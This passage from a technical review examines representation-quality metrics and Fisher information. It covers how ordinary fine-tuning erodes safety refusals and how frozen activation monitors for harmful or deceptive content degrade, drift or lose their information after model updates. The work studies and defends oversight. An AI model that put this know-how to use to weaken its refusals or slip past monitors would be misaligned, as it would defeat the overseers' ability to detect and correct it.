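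The proof has a gap at small t, where the law is supposed to hold. The update's length is proportional to t, so the quadratic approximation leaves an error of up to order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. A quartic start is still plausible. If the first direction had exactly zero Fisher information, the cubic term would have to vanish, because a KL divergence can't be negative. But the published argument lacks this step and assumes only that the overlap with the sharp directions is small. Any remaining overlap contributes a distance proportional to t, which dominates at small t.

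The approximation also breaks down once the weights have moved far. An appendix allows the Fisher matrix to change along the path, but only within a small neighbourhood of the starting point. The law therefore has little bearing on long fine-tuning, and the paper's claim that damage is inevitable applies only where all three conditions hold.

#### What the experiments tested

The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers computed gradients on 100 safe responses from the BeaverTails dataset, compressed them with a random projection, and formed a Fisher block for each weight matrix. The theory uses the true Fisher, but gradients on dataset responses give the empirical Fisher. The spectra fell steeply, as the first condition requires. However, 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so some of that concentration was guaranteed.

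They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, δᵀFδ, from the final weight changes. A language model rated the harmfulness of each model's answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table includes LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA |
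|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| School maths | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

When all the weights were trained, the overlap score was generally higher for the more damaging datasets. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because training on them breaks safety. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to the damage. Two of the Llama LoRA runs caused no measurable harm, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

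The score measures an actual update, so rescaling the weights doesn't distort it the way it distorts the trace. But the score grows with the update's size as well as depending on its direction, so the obvious baseline is the update's plain squared length, which the paper doesn't report. The researchers also didn't measure how much the path bends, because that required too much computation, so the quartic law remains untested.

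### Sharpness before and after refusals fail

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how the Fisher information changes when refusals fail. They gave some copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Then they fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the Llama models answered unsafely.

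| Starting model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | After 100, LoRA | After 5,000, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did most of its damage within the first 100 examples. Training on 5,000 examples took 50 times as many steps, which would multiply a quantity that grows with the fourth power of the number of steps by more than six million. This shows how quickly training leaves the regime the law describes, but it doesn't test the law, because an unsafe-answer rate can't exceed 100%.

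Guo and colleagues measured Fisher information on 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the targets, and on 100 SciQ science questions with the correct answers as the targets. Both sets of targets are labels, so these are empirical Fisher matrices. On the baseline model, the top eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured total for safety and 27% for science. Safety training lowered the top safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the safety eigenvalue for the last layer's feed-forward output projection rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science. In the middle layers, the safety eigenvalue kept falling. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow late pathway that turns detection into refusal.

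A simpler explanation for the hundredfold fall may be that the model had learned its training targets. The 100 harmful prompts came from the safety training data, and an empirical Fisher shrinks as a model learns its targets. Because the matrix squares the gradients, gradients ten times smaller would be enough. The later rise could likewise mean that refusals had become less probable. This explanation accounts less well for the pattern across layers, since a generally worse fit would not obviously sharpen the last layer and flatten the middle ones. Repeating the measurement with answers sampled from the model would help to separate the two explanations.

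Even at face value, the numbers give little support for using sharpness to predict unsafe answers after fine-tuning. The aligned model was about a hundred times flatter than the baseline before fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised its unsafe-answer rate from 0 to 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the baseline. The sharpening in the last layer appeared in a model that had already lost many of its refusals.

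Other evidence supports part of the pathway account. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after the 100-example fine-tuning, and starting each answer with an apology cut the most heavily aligned Llama model's rate of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. Neither treatment seems likely to have taught the model from scratch what a harmful request is. Copying the last layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because those activations determine the next token almost directly, which makes nearly complete transfer expected.

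The contrast with general ability is also weaker than Guo and colleagues suggest. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.1% to 47.2% in the most heavily aligned Llama model after training on 100 examples. LoRA preserved both refusals and MMLU accuracy much better than ordinary fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues attribute this to lower sharpness in the late layers, but they measured sharpness only for ordinary fine-tuning.

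Both fine-tuning studies chose prompts for their relevance to safety and computed gradients on safe responses, so their Fisher measurements depend a good deal on human judgement about the task. Even if these measurements predict a loss of refusals, that is not evidence that Fisher information computed on arbitrary text would also predict it.

### Adversarial inputs

The input-space Fisher matrix is by definition connected to robustness, because it measures how much small edits to an input change the model's output. To second order, an adversary's best edit of a given length lies along the matrix's top eigenvector. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, propose its eigenvalues as a measure of local vulnerability in image classifiers. They searched for the smallest edit that fooled a network, and report that larger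 eigenvalues went with greater vulnerability. Computing their matrix needs no labels because it averages over the model's own class probabilities. They also trained a classifier to recognise adversarial images from the eigenvalues, which does need labels.

Shen and Zhang (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher*, add the trace of the Fisher information matrix to the training loss because it is an upper bound on the top eigenvalue. The bound is fairly tight for a classifier. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) derives the score for each class as the gradient of that class's output minus the probability-weighted average gradient. With K classes, these vectors span at most K − 1 directions, so with ten classes the top eigenvalue is at least a ninth of the trace. *Measuring Model Robustness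 via Fisher Information* (2026) is a recent proposal to use input-space Fisher information as a robustness measure.

A low eigenvalue can still reflect confidence alone. At the toy point (3, 1), multiplying the probe's weights by ten lowers the top input eigenvalue from 0.197 to 0.0045. The decision boundary does not move, so reducing the second coordinate by slightly more than 1 changes the answer with either set of weights. At the boundary, the eigenvalue rises from 0.25 to 25. A network could therefore lower its Fisher score on the training images by becoming more confident, without requiring larger edits to change its answers. Comparing models at similar confidence levels, or directly measuring the smallest edit that changes the answer, would reveal this.

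### How uneven is sensitivity inside a network?

Fisher information over activations comes closest to a property of representations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, compute it for language models as

G = JᵀHJ,

where J describes how the final representation responds to a change at an earlier layer, and H is the Fisher matrix of the next-token distribution with respect to that final representation. The computation needs text but no correct answers.

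In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 activations per token at each layer, the effective rank of G (computed from its normalised eigenvalues) had a median of 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. The largest eigenvalue was tens of millions of times the smallest. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, the median effective rank was between 3 and 6 at every layer tested. The estimates for these two models come from an approximation that keeps only 50 directions, which limits the effective rank to 50, but they are well below that limit.

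This effective rank measures something different from the one computed from the covariance of the activations, because the covariance spectrum shows where activations vary, while the spectrum of G shows where a change would affect the next token. These directions can differ. For example, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2 and barely changed its predictions.

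Wang and colleagues tested G's practical value by using it for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They steered the models towards different verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run", and measured the unwanted change in the probabilities of unrelated words. For the same change in verb form in GPT-2 Small, steering that ignored G caused a median of 1.3 times as much unwanted change as steering that used G. In the early and middle layers of the larger models, the ratio was 1.8 for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. In their deepest layers, the advantage of using G was not significant.

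Some advantage was built in, because G is, to second order, the quantity that the method minimises. But the advantage persisted at practical step sizes. In a separate study of small synthetic models, the steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range in which the theory guarantees the predicted KL value, yet the chosen direction remained almost identical to the best one. Fisher information may therefore rank directions usefully even where its numerical predictions are unreliable.

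G has the same weakness as the geometric metrics when it is used to compare representations. Multiplying all the activations by t and adjusting the next layer to compensate leaves the model's outputs unchanged but divides G by t². Stretching some directions more than others can also change G's effective rank, much as whitening changes the effective rank of the covariance.

Also, a direction with a low value can still carry information, because G measures only effects on the next token and ignores effects fifty tokens later. A safety monitor may need to watch a direction that barely affects the next token.

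## How the metrics compare on the same models

Researchers usually test a metric in the paper that proposes it, on models they chose, so results for different metrics are hard to compare. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compares seven metrics, all proposed by other researchers, on the same 260 pretrained image models.

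They took each model's representations from the last layer before any classifier or projector and compared the metrics with the accuracy of a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour probe. They fitted the linear probe in a single step by least squares, with a very small ridge penalty. The nearest-neighbour probe gives each test image the label of the training image whose representation is most similar to its own by cosine similarity. The six main datasets cover everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), food, flowers, scenes (Places-365) and satellite images (EuroSAT).

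Many of the 260 models are closely related. At least 18 are ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training, and the base and large DINOv2 networks appear to be listed twice, from two repositories. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore grouped the models by architecture, width and training objective, and estimated uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap. This method draws whole groups at random with replacement and recomputes the correlation, repeating both steps 1,000 times. Related models are always drawn together, so they are not treated as independent evidence.

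The table gives Spearman correlations with linear-probe accuracy. Bold marks those that were still significant after a correction for multiple tests.

| Metric | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | **−0.60** | **−0.63** | **−0.37** | **−0.76** | **−0.18** | **−0.21** |
| RankMe | **0.24** | **0.22** | **0.38** | 0.09 | **0.46** | **0.42** |
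| RankMe divided by width | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.01 | **−0.55** |
| Stable rank | **0.23** | 0.10 | **0.41** | **0.41** | **0.30** | **−0.26** |
| Condition number | **0.33** | 0.16 | **0.27** | 0.15 | **0.37** | **0.55** |
| Self-Cluster | −0.18 | −0.09 | **−0.30** | **−0.26** | **−0.27** | 0.09 |
| Diffusion spectral entropy | 0.20 | 0.11 | **0.31** | **0.26** | **0.29** | −0.09 |

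Intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, is the only metric with a significant correlation of the same sign on all six datasets. Lower dimension went with higher accuracy, as Ansuini and colleagues had found for 14 classifiers, and the nearest-neighbour probe gave similar figures. The link is strong for objects and flowers but weak for scenes and satellite images. After Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, the correlation was −0.67 on ImageNet, −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and −0.02 on Places-365. (Most of the models had trained on ImageNet, so results for that dataset need some caution.)

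α-ReQ did badly enough that they dropped it from later analyses. Its value depends on which eigenvalues one fits the line to. On Flowers-102, the correlation between α and accuracy was 0.32 with one range of eigenvalues and −0.29 with another. Among models with α below 1, those closer to 1 tended to be less accurate on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365, the opposite of what Agrawal and colleagues proposed.

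### How pooling hides or creates a correlation

RankMe correlates weakly with accuracy across all 260 models, but much more strongly within a single architecture. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.24 overall, but 0.82 among ConvNeXt models, 0.90 among RegNets, 0.84 among ResNets and 0.60 among vision transformers. It was positive and significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of these four architectures and the six datasets.

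In an invented example, families A and B each contain four models, and within each family, models with higher scores always have higher accuracy. But family B's models have somewhat higher scores and lower accuracy overall than family A's.

| Model | Score | Accuracy | Rank by score | Rank by accuracy | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 80% | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| A2 | 200 | 82% | 2 | 6 | 16 |
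| A3 | 300 | 84% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| A4 | 400 | 86% | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| B1 | 250 | 72% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 350 | 74% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| B3 | 450 | 76% | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| B4 | 550 | 78% | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Within each family ρ is 1, but the difference between the families cancels this out when all eight models are ranked together. The squared rank differences then sum to 90, so ρ is 1 − 6 × 90/(8 × 63), or −0.07.

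Pooling can also create a correlation. Suppose instead that the scores run from 100 to 400 in family A and from 500 to 800 in family B. As the score rises, accuracy falls from 78% to 72% in A and from 86% to 80% in B. Then ρ is −1 within each family but 0.52 across all eight models, because family B has both higher scores and higher accuracy.

Splitting the models by architecture removes this problem but leaves width as a confounder. RankMe cannot exceed a representation's width, and the larger, more accurate networks in a family are often wider. For example, representations have 512 entries in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 but 2,048 in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Among RegNets on EuroSAT, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was 0.80, but dividing RankMe by width changed it to −0.83.

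Arputharaj and colleagues also split the models into four bands by width. Within these bands, RankMe's correlation with linear-probe accuracy was significantly positive in only 3 of 24 cases, all among the widest models, and significantly negative in two. Differences in width may therefore explain much of RankMe's success within architectures. However, the bands mix architectures, so pooling could be hiding a real correlation within the bands too. Testing which explanation is right would require groups of models matched in both architecture and width, and most such groups would be small.

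Intrinsic dimension did better. Its correlation was significantly negative in 16 of the 24 cases, but significantly positive in one. Among ResNets, the correlation was not significant on four of the six datasets.

### Two relational metrics that are almost the same measurement

Self-Cluster and diffusion spectral entropy both start from comparisons between pairs of inputs. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023), in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, introduced Self-Cluster to measure how tightly representations bunch together. Scale every representation to length 1, and let m be the average squared cosine between different inputs. Vectors spread evenly over d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, and identical vectors have one of 1. Their formula then simplifies to

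Self-Cluster = (m − 1/d)/(1 − 1/d),

which is 0 for an even spread and 1 for complete collapse.

Self-Cluster is closer to the spectral metrics than its definition suggests. For a large sample, m is almost exactly 1 divided by the participation ratio of the scaled, uncentred representations. Self-Cluster therefore responds strongly to an offset shared by all the representations. For many inputs spread over the square around (10, 0) described under anisotropy, it is 0.96, and subtracting the mean reduces it to 0. This sensitivity may explain why Self-Cluster was close to 1 for many vision transformers trained with labels, including accurate ones.

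Diffusion spectral entropy converts the distance between each pair of representations into a similarity, exp(−distance²/2σ²), normalises the matrix of these similarities, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. A small σ would make the metric sensitive to local structure, but Arputharaj and colleagues used the default σ of 10 on vectors of length 1. Squared distances between such vectors are at most 4, so every similarity lies between 0.98 and 1. In that range the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the matrix depends on the same cosines as Self-Cluster. The correlation between the two metrics was about −0.999 on all six datasets, so reporting both does not give a conclusion independent support.

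Both metrics also agreed much better with the nearest-neighbour probe than with the linear one. On CIFAR-100, for example, Self-Cluster's correlation with accuracy was −0.18 for the linear probe and −0.53 for the nearest-neighbour probe. Part of this difference is probably due to shared method, since the metrics and the nearest-neighbour probe all compare cosines.

Diffusion spectral entropy did better in a more controlled comparison. *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024) examined three groups of 200 small classifiers each. Networks in the same group shared an architecture and initial weights, and differed only in learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Entropy increased with test accuracy in all three groups, whereas its correlation with linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 0.04 among the 209 models trained with labels in the larger study. Some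 of the 600 small networks probably had settings that made them train badly, so the trend within each group may mainly reflect the difference between failed runs and the rest.

### The condition number and the probe

The condition number, κ, is the largest singular value of X divided by the smallest nonzero one. It affects a least-squares probe because the solver divides by each singular value. If the singular values are 1 and 0.01, κ is 100, and an error of 0.01 in the training targets changes the fitted weight by 0.01 along the first direction but by 1 along the second. A nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to fit, so κ should not affect it.

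Switching to that probe reduced κ's correlation with accuracy from 0.33 to 0.04 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.37 to 0.04 on Places-365. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that κ's apparent success came from the solver, not the representations. Both probes use the same representations, so a correlation that changes with the probe is poor evidence about the information in the representations.

The solver can't be the whole explanation. A high κ should make the least-squares fit worse, yet models with a higher κ were more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues trained linear probes by gradient descent instead, κ still correlated with accuracy on CIFAR-100 at about 0.35. Width is another possible explanation, because wider representations tend to have a higher κ and also give a linear probe more coordinates. The correlation on CIFAR-100 was 0.55 within the narrowest width band but at most 0.15 within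 the others.

### Do the metrics measure the same thing?

Campbell and Fiske held that different measures of one attribute should agree with each other, and agree less with measures of something else. The metrics in this comparison do poorly on both criteria. RankMe rises as a spectrum becomes more even, while κ falls, yet both correlate positively with accuracy on every main dataset. Their correlations would have opposite signs if both measured evenness and evenness were quality. Both metrics also tend to grow with width, which is the kind of irrelevant attribute that a test of discriminant validity should rule out.

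For several metrics, the correlation with accuracy also changes sign with the dataset, the probe or the training objective. Stable rank correlated positively with accuracy on images of food and flowers but negatively on satellite images. On DTD, a dataset of textures, RankMe had a correlation of −0.40 with linear-probe accuracy and 0.53 with nearest-neighbour accuracy.

| Metric, dataset and probe | Self-supervised models | Models trained with labels |
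|---|---|---|
| RankMe divided by width, CIFAR-100, linear | 0.61 | −0.36 |
| Self-Cluster, DTD, linear | −0.68 | 0.37 |
| Intrinsic dimension, EuroSAT, nearest neighbour | 0.52 | −0.36 |

All six correlations are significant, so noise alone is unlikely to explain them. Some self-supervised methods explicitly push representations apart, so within that group a good spread may indicate that training worked. Training with labels does not explicitly push them apart. One could still use a metric within one of these groups, but any claim that higher is better would have to specify the training objective, the task and the probe.

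#### The earlier comparison

Tsitsulin and colleagues had already found no metric that worked everywhere. They tested image classifiers trained with labels, using more than 30 models on ImageNet's training images and more than 1,000 on its validation images. Many of the correlations with test accuracy that they found on the training images fell to near zero on the validation images. RankMe failed in both tests.

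The validation test changed the models and the images at the same time, so the reason for the drop is unclear. Sample size may have contributed. RankMe and stable rank needed about 16,000 images to come within 5% of their values on the full training set. κ needed about 65,000, and the validation set has only 50,000.

Their second experiment is more informative because they damaged the data deliberately. They used DeepWalk, which assigns a vector to each node of a network graph (such as a paper in a citation network). They deleted connections from nine graphs, either at random or in a way that kept the whole graph connected, and correlated each metric with node classification accuracy. The table gives averages over the nine graphs.

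| Metric | Random thinning | Thinning that keeps the graph connected |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.45 | −0.47 |
| Stable rank | 0.56 | −0.46 |
| α-ReQ | −0.50 | 0.48 |
| Self-Cluster | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Coherence | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On a graph built from handwritten digits, RankMe's correlation was 1.00 under one kind of thinning and −0.96 under the other. As with Wang's damaged language models, the sign depended on the kind of damage. Self-Cluster's average correlation was positive under both kinds of thinning, so more clustered vectors were better, which is the opposite of the general pattern among self-supervised image models.

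Coherence, which measures how strongly the singular vectors concentrate on individual inputs or coordinates, did best on the graphs, but it was one of the metrics that Tsitsulin and colleagues proposed. Shestov's topological metric also beat older metrics, including a version of coherence, on finance, user-behaviour and recommendation data in the paper that introduced it. Comparisons by researchers who aren't proposing a metric therefore deserve more weight.

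### Sensitivity and specificity

A metric should respond to changes that affect what a model can do and ignore changes that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, called these requirements sensitivity and specificity. They applied the requirements to measures of how different two representations are, but both also apply to a score for a single representation. In the four-point example, effective rank meets neither requirement, because it responds to whitening but not to a rotation that breaks a frozen probe.

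Ding and colleagues tested sensitivity by deleting the principal components of a BERT layer, starting with the smallest. They compared the layer's distance from its original version with the distance between two BERT models that differed only in random seed. Under the similarity measure CKA, the first distance did not exceed the second until 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Another measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), failed the test of specificity. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two such models was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

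They then replaced these intuitive tests with a numerical one. They collected representations that differed in known ways and took the most accurate as a reference. For each of the others, they recorded the gap in accuracy from the reference and the distance the metric assigned between the two, then correlated the gaps with the distances. The correlation depended heavily on which accuracy they used. With probe accuracy after deleting components, ρ was 0.75 for CKA and 0.87 for PWCCA, but with image classifiers' accuracy on corrupted images, it was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for the best alternative.

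The numerical test also showed that one of the intuitions needed correcting, because random seeds can change how a model behaves on unfamiliar data. A measure that ignored every difference between seeds would miss those changes.

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to 24 similarity measures and six tests. Two of the tests use differences in the models' accuracy or predictions as the standard, and the other four use a standard set by the design of the experiment. For example, they trained some image, text and graph models on data with an artificial shortcut that revealed the label, then checked whether each measure could distinguish models that relied on the shortcut from models that did not. In the examples they highlight, CKA separated the groups perfectly for images and graphs but poorly for text. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models,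 eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models.

A good way to test label-free metrics would be to compare models trained to differ in a known way. For example, a researcher could train two groups of models with matching sizes and architectures, one on correct labels and the other on random labels, and would know in advance that only the first group had learned something general. If a metric ranked the second group higher, size or architecture couldn't explain the result.

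### What a fair validation needs

The most basic requirement is enough independent models. A standard approximation converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1.06/(n − 3)), and converts the results back. It gives these 95% intervals:

| Independent models | Observed ρ = 0.3 | Observed ρ = 0.6 | Observed ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.42 to 0.79 | −0.07 to 0.90 | 0.32 to 0.95 |
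| 32 | −0.07 to 0.59 | 0.31 to 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.47 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| 260 | 0.18 to 0.41 | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.75 to 0.84 |

With 10 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with both no relationship and a very strong one. Ten models are also too few to show that a metric with ρ = 0.8 is better than one with ρ = 0.6. The confidence intervals assume that the models are independent, so they are too narrow for 260 models that include many near-copies, or for 260 checkpoints of one training run.

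Comparing models in pairs does not solve the problem. The accuracy test in ReSi uses ten models per dataset that differ only in random seed, which makes 45 pairs. The smallest correlations that Klabunde and colleagues mark as significant are about 0.29, the usual threshold for 45 independent observations. But each model appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Ding and colleagues avoided p-values on two of their benchmarks for a similar reason.

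The models should be trained in ways that match the metric's intended use. If a developer wants to know whether an update improved a model, the best evidence comes from versions of one model with the same architecture and width. These should include both helpful and harmful updates, with several seeds for each kind. A varied collection like the 260 image models provides evidence about how to choose among models from many sources. Analysis of such a collection has to control for parameter count and width, and results should be reported within architectures as well as overall.

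Researchers should also fix the direction of the relationship, the layer and the formula before they see any accuracies. Suppose someone tries seven unrelated metrics, none of which predicts anything, and accepts a correlation of either sign at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. Counting only correlations with the predicted sign reduces that chance to 16%. Fixing the direction matters because researchers have proposed both higher and lower dimension as signs of quality, so they can find a theory to explain almost any result.

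Finally, a metric needs to improve on a baseline. For language models, held-out loss was hard to improve on. For image models, parameter count is easy to look up, and a nearest-neighbour probe needs some labelled images but no training. Controlling for parameter count, as Arputharaj and colleagues did for intrinsic dimension, shows whether the metric adds information beyond model size. To find out whether the metric is worth using, researchers can check whether adding it to the baseline improves predictions for new models, as Shivagunde and colleagues did for language models.

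## Whether the metrics predict monitorability

A safety monitor has to detect one property, such as deception or a harmful request, a narrower task than that of most classifiers in these comparisons. It usually relies on a probe that a developer trained before the latest change to the model. After that change, the layer may no longer encode the property, or may encode it in a form that no linear probe can read. It is also possible that a refitted linear probe could read the property well, but the frozen probe in use no longer can.

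Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate these cases with five levels of monitoring. They start with the original probe, then allow a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a different layer and finally a different model. In one image classifier, after an intervention on the ninth layer, the original probe for a photograph's background had an AUROC of 0.44 at that layer, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, so the layer still held the information, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

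### What a label-free metric could detect

Except in extreme cases, such as complete collapse, a label-free metric cannot show that a layer has stopped encoding a property, because a falling score does not identify which distinctions have weakened. For example, a layer can lose the one direction that a deception monitor uses and keep thousands of others.

Whether a refitted probe can read the property depends on how far apart the two classes lie compared with the spread within each class, and only labels define the classes. A spectrum could still predict whether the probe succeeds, on average, if losses of readable information tend to come with changes in the spectrum, which has to be tested empirically.

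The rotation proof shows that no function of the spectrum alone can predict whether a frozen probe still works after an update. A developer who has the old probe and the old activations can check this without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and comparing the probe's scores. If the probe ranks the prompts in the same order as before, its AUROC on those prompts is unchanged, whatever the labels are. In the toy case, a 90-degree rotation changes the probe's scores from 1, −1, 1, −1 to 3, 3, −3, −3. The correlation between the two lists is 0, which reveals the failure. The check works for properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, but less well for properties of the response, such as whether the model deceives, because an update can change them.

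### Frozen probes after ordinary updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four properties: whether a prompt is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether it describes a high-stakes situation, and whether a request is unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one. The probes read the last token of the prompt at six layers. Duan then froze them and tested them after twelve model updates: five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter, which trains on top of a quantized model.

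| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage also depended on the property being probed. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for the really-unsafe probe. The last figure is a little surprising because one of the adapters was trained specifically on refusals and safety, and it suggests that changing a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe that monitors it.

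AUROC understates the practical loss. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. (That estimate is rough, since the test set had at most 150 negative prompts, so a 1% rate allows one or two false alarms.)

The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe, but they are far from independent. The five probes for each layer share most of their training data, and merging an adapter made almost no difference. In the main test, each model had only four distinct adapters, so Duan's confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appeared in both models.

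Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 of these cases, and the median probe recovered 98% of the lost performance. The old probes had stopped working, but fine-tuning had mostly left the information in place and readable.

#### Which signals predicted the loss

Duan also tried to predict the change in AUROC from information available before testing the updated model. Predictions based only on the model, property, update and layer had a Spearman correlation of 0.669 with the observed change. Adding the probe's original performance and quantities derived from it raised the correlation to 0.681, and adding geometric features raised it to 0.703.

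Those geometric features include the distance between class averages, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, and the probe's margins, all of which need labels. They also include the size of the probe's weights and the entropy of its scores, which need no new labels but do need the old probe, which was trained on labelled data. They do not include effective rank, intrinsic dimension, anisotropy or Fisher information, so the gain of 0.022 is not evidence for any of those metrics.

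The predictor worked reasonably well on kinds of update it had not seen, with a correlation of 0.717, compared with 0.581 for the best lookup table of averages. On an unseen model its advantage was small, 0.669 against 0.643, although two models are too few for a firm conclusion. Duan recommends that developers with limited budgets use such a predictor to decide which monitors to retest first, but warns against using it in place of retesting.

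Duan suggests that personal information may lie in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. Nobody has tested this for these probes, but it fits Holmström and colleagues' finding that linear probes could decode language identity only from the lowest-variance components. If Duan is right, counts that weight directions by variance will be least sensitive to the directions that the most fragile monitors use.

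### Drift moves information and collapse removes it

Duan also repaired frozen probes without labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, finds the linear map that best turns the new activations back into the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, requiring the map to regain only half of the lost AUROC, but the actual recovery was much better. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse. The paired activations therefore held enough information to undo the change, but a spectrum discards the pairing that the repair needs.

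In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found a case where no such repair exists. The experiments used small language models trained on template stories, so the correct name, place and object for every activation were known. After 1,500 further training steps, frozen probes performed almost at chance. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored their performance in all nine cases tested, including pairs of separately trained models. Dingeto calls this drift.

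The other failure, collapse, came from a training objective that pulled each activation towards a reconstruction made from a written description of it. Details missing from the reconstruction disappeared from the activations, and freshly trained probes also lost accuracy. This happened at every strength Dingeto tried, while the model's perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text) stayed the same.

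Collapse is therefore where a label-free geometric metric could help most. Held-out loss, the baseline that spectral statistics had difficulty outperforming on damaged language models, would not have revealed it. The objective also reduced variation outside the directions that the reconstruction preserved, so effective rank probably fell. But Dingeto does not report effective rank, and drift might also have changed it. Rotation alone accounted for only about half of the recovery from drift. The rest required a map that also stretched the space along some directions, which, unlike rotation, changes the spectrum. Effective rank might therefore fail to distinguish lost information from information that a simple map can recover.

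Information can also become less readable during ordinary training. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with extra predictors that made it easy for a probe to tell which of 64 common words had occurred in the recent text, then continued training without those predictors. The probes' AUROC started at 0.98 to 0.99 and fell to about 0.84 after 250 steps and 0.80 after 2,000, close to the 0.78 of a model that had never had the predictors. Dingeto refitted the probes at every checkpoint, so stale probes cannot explain the decline. This is a single run, and information about the words was probably more useful to the extra predictors than to the model. Still, it shows that the 98% recovery in Duan's study does not always hold.

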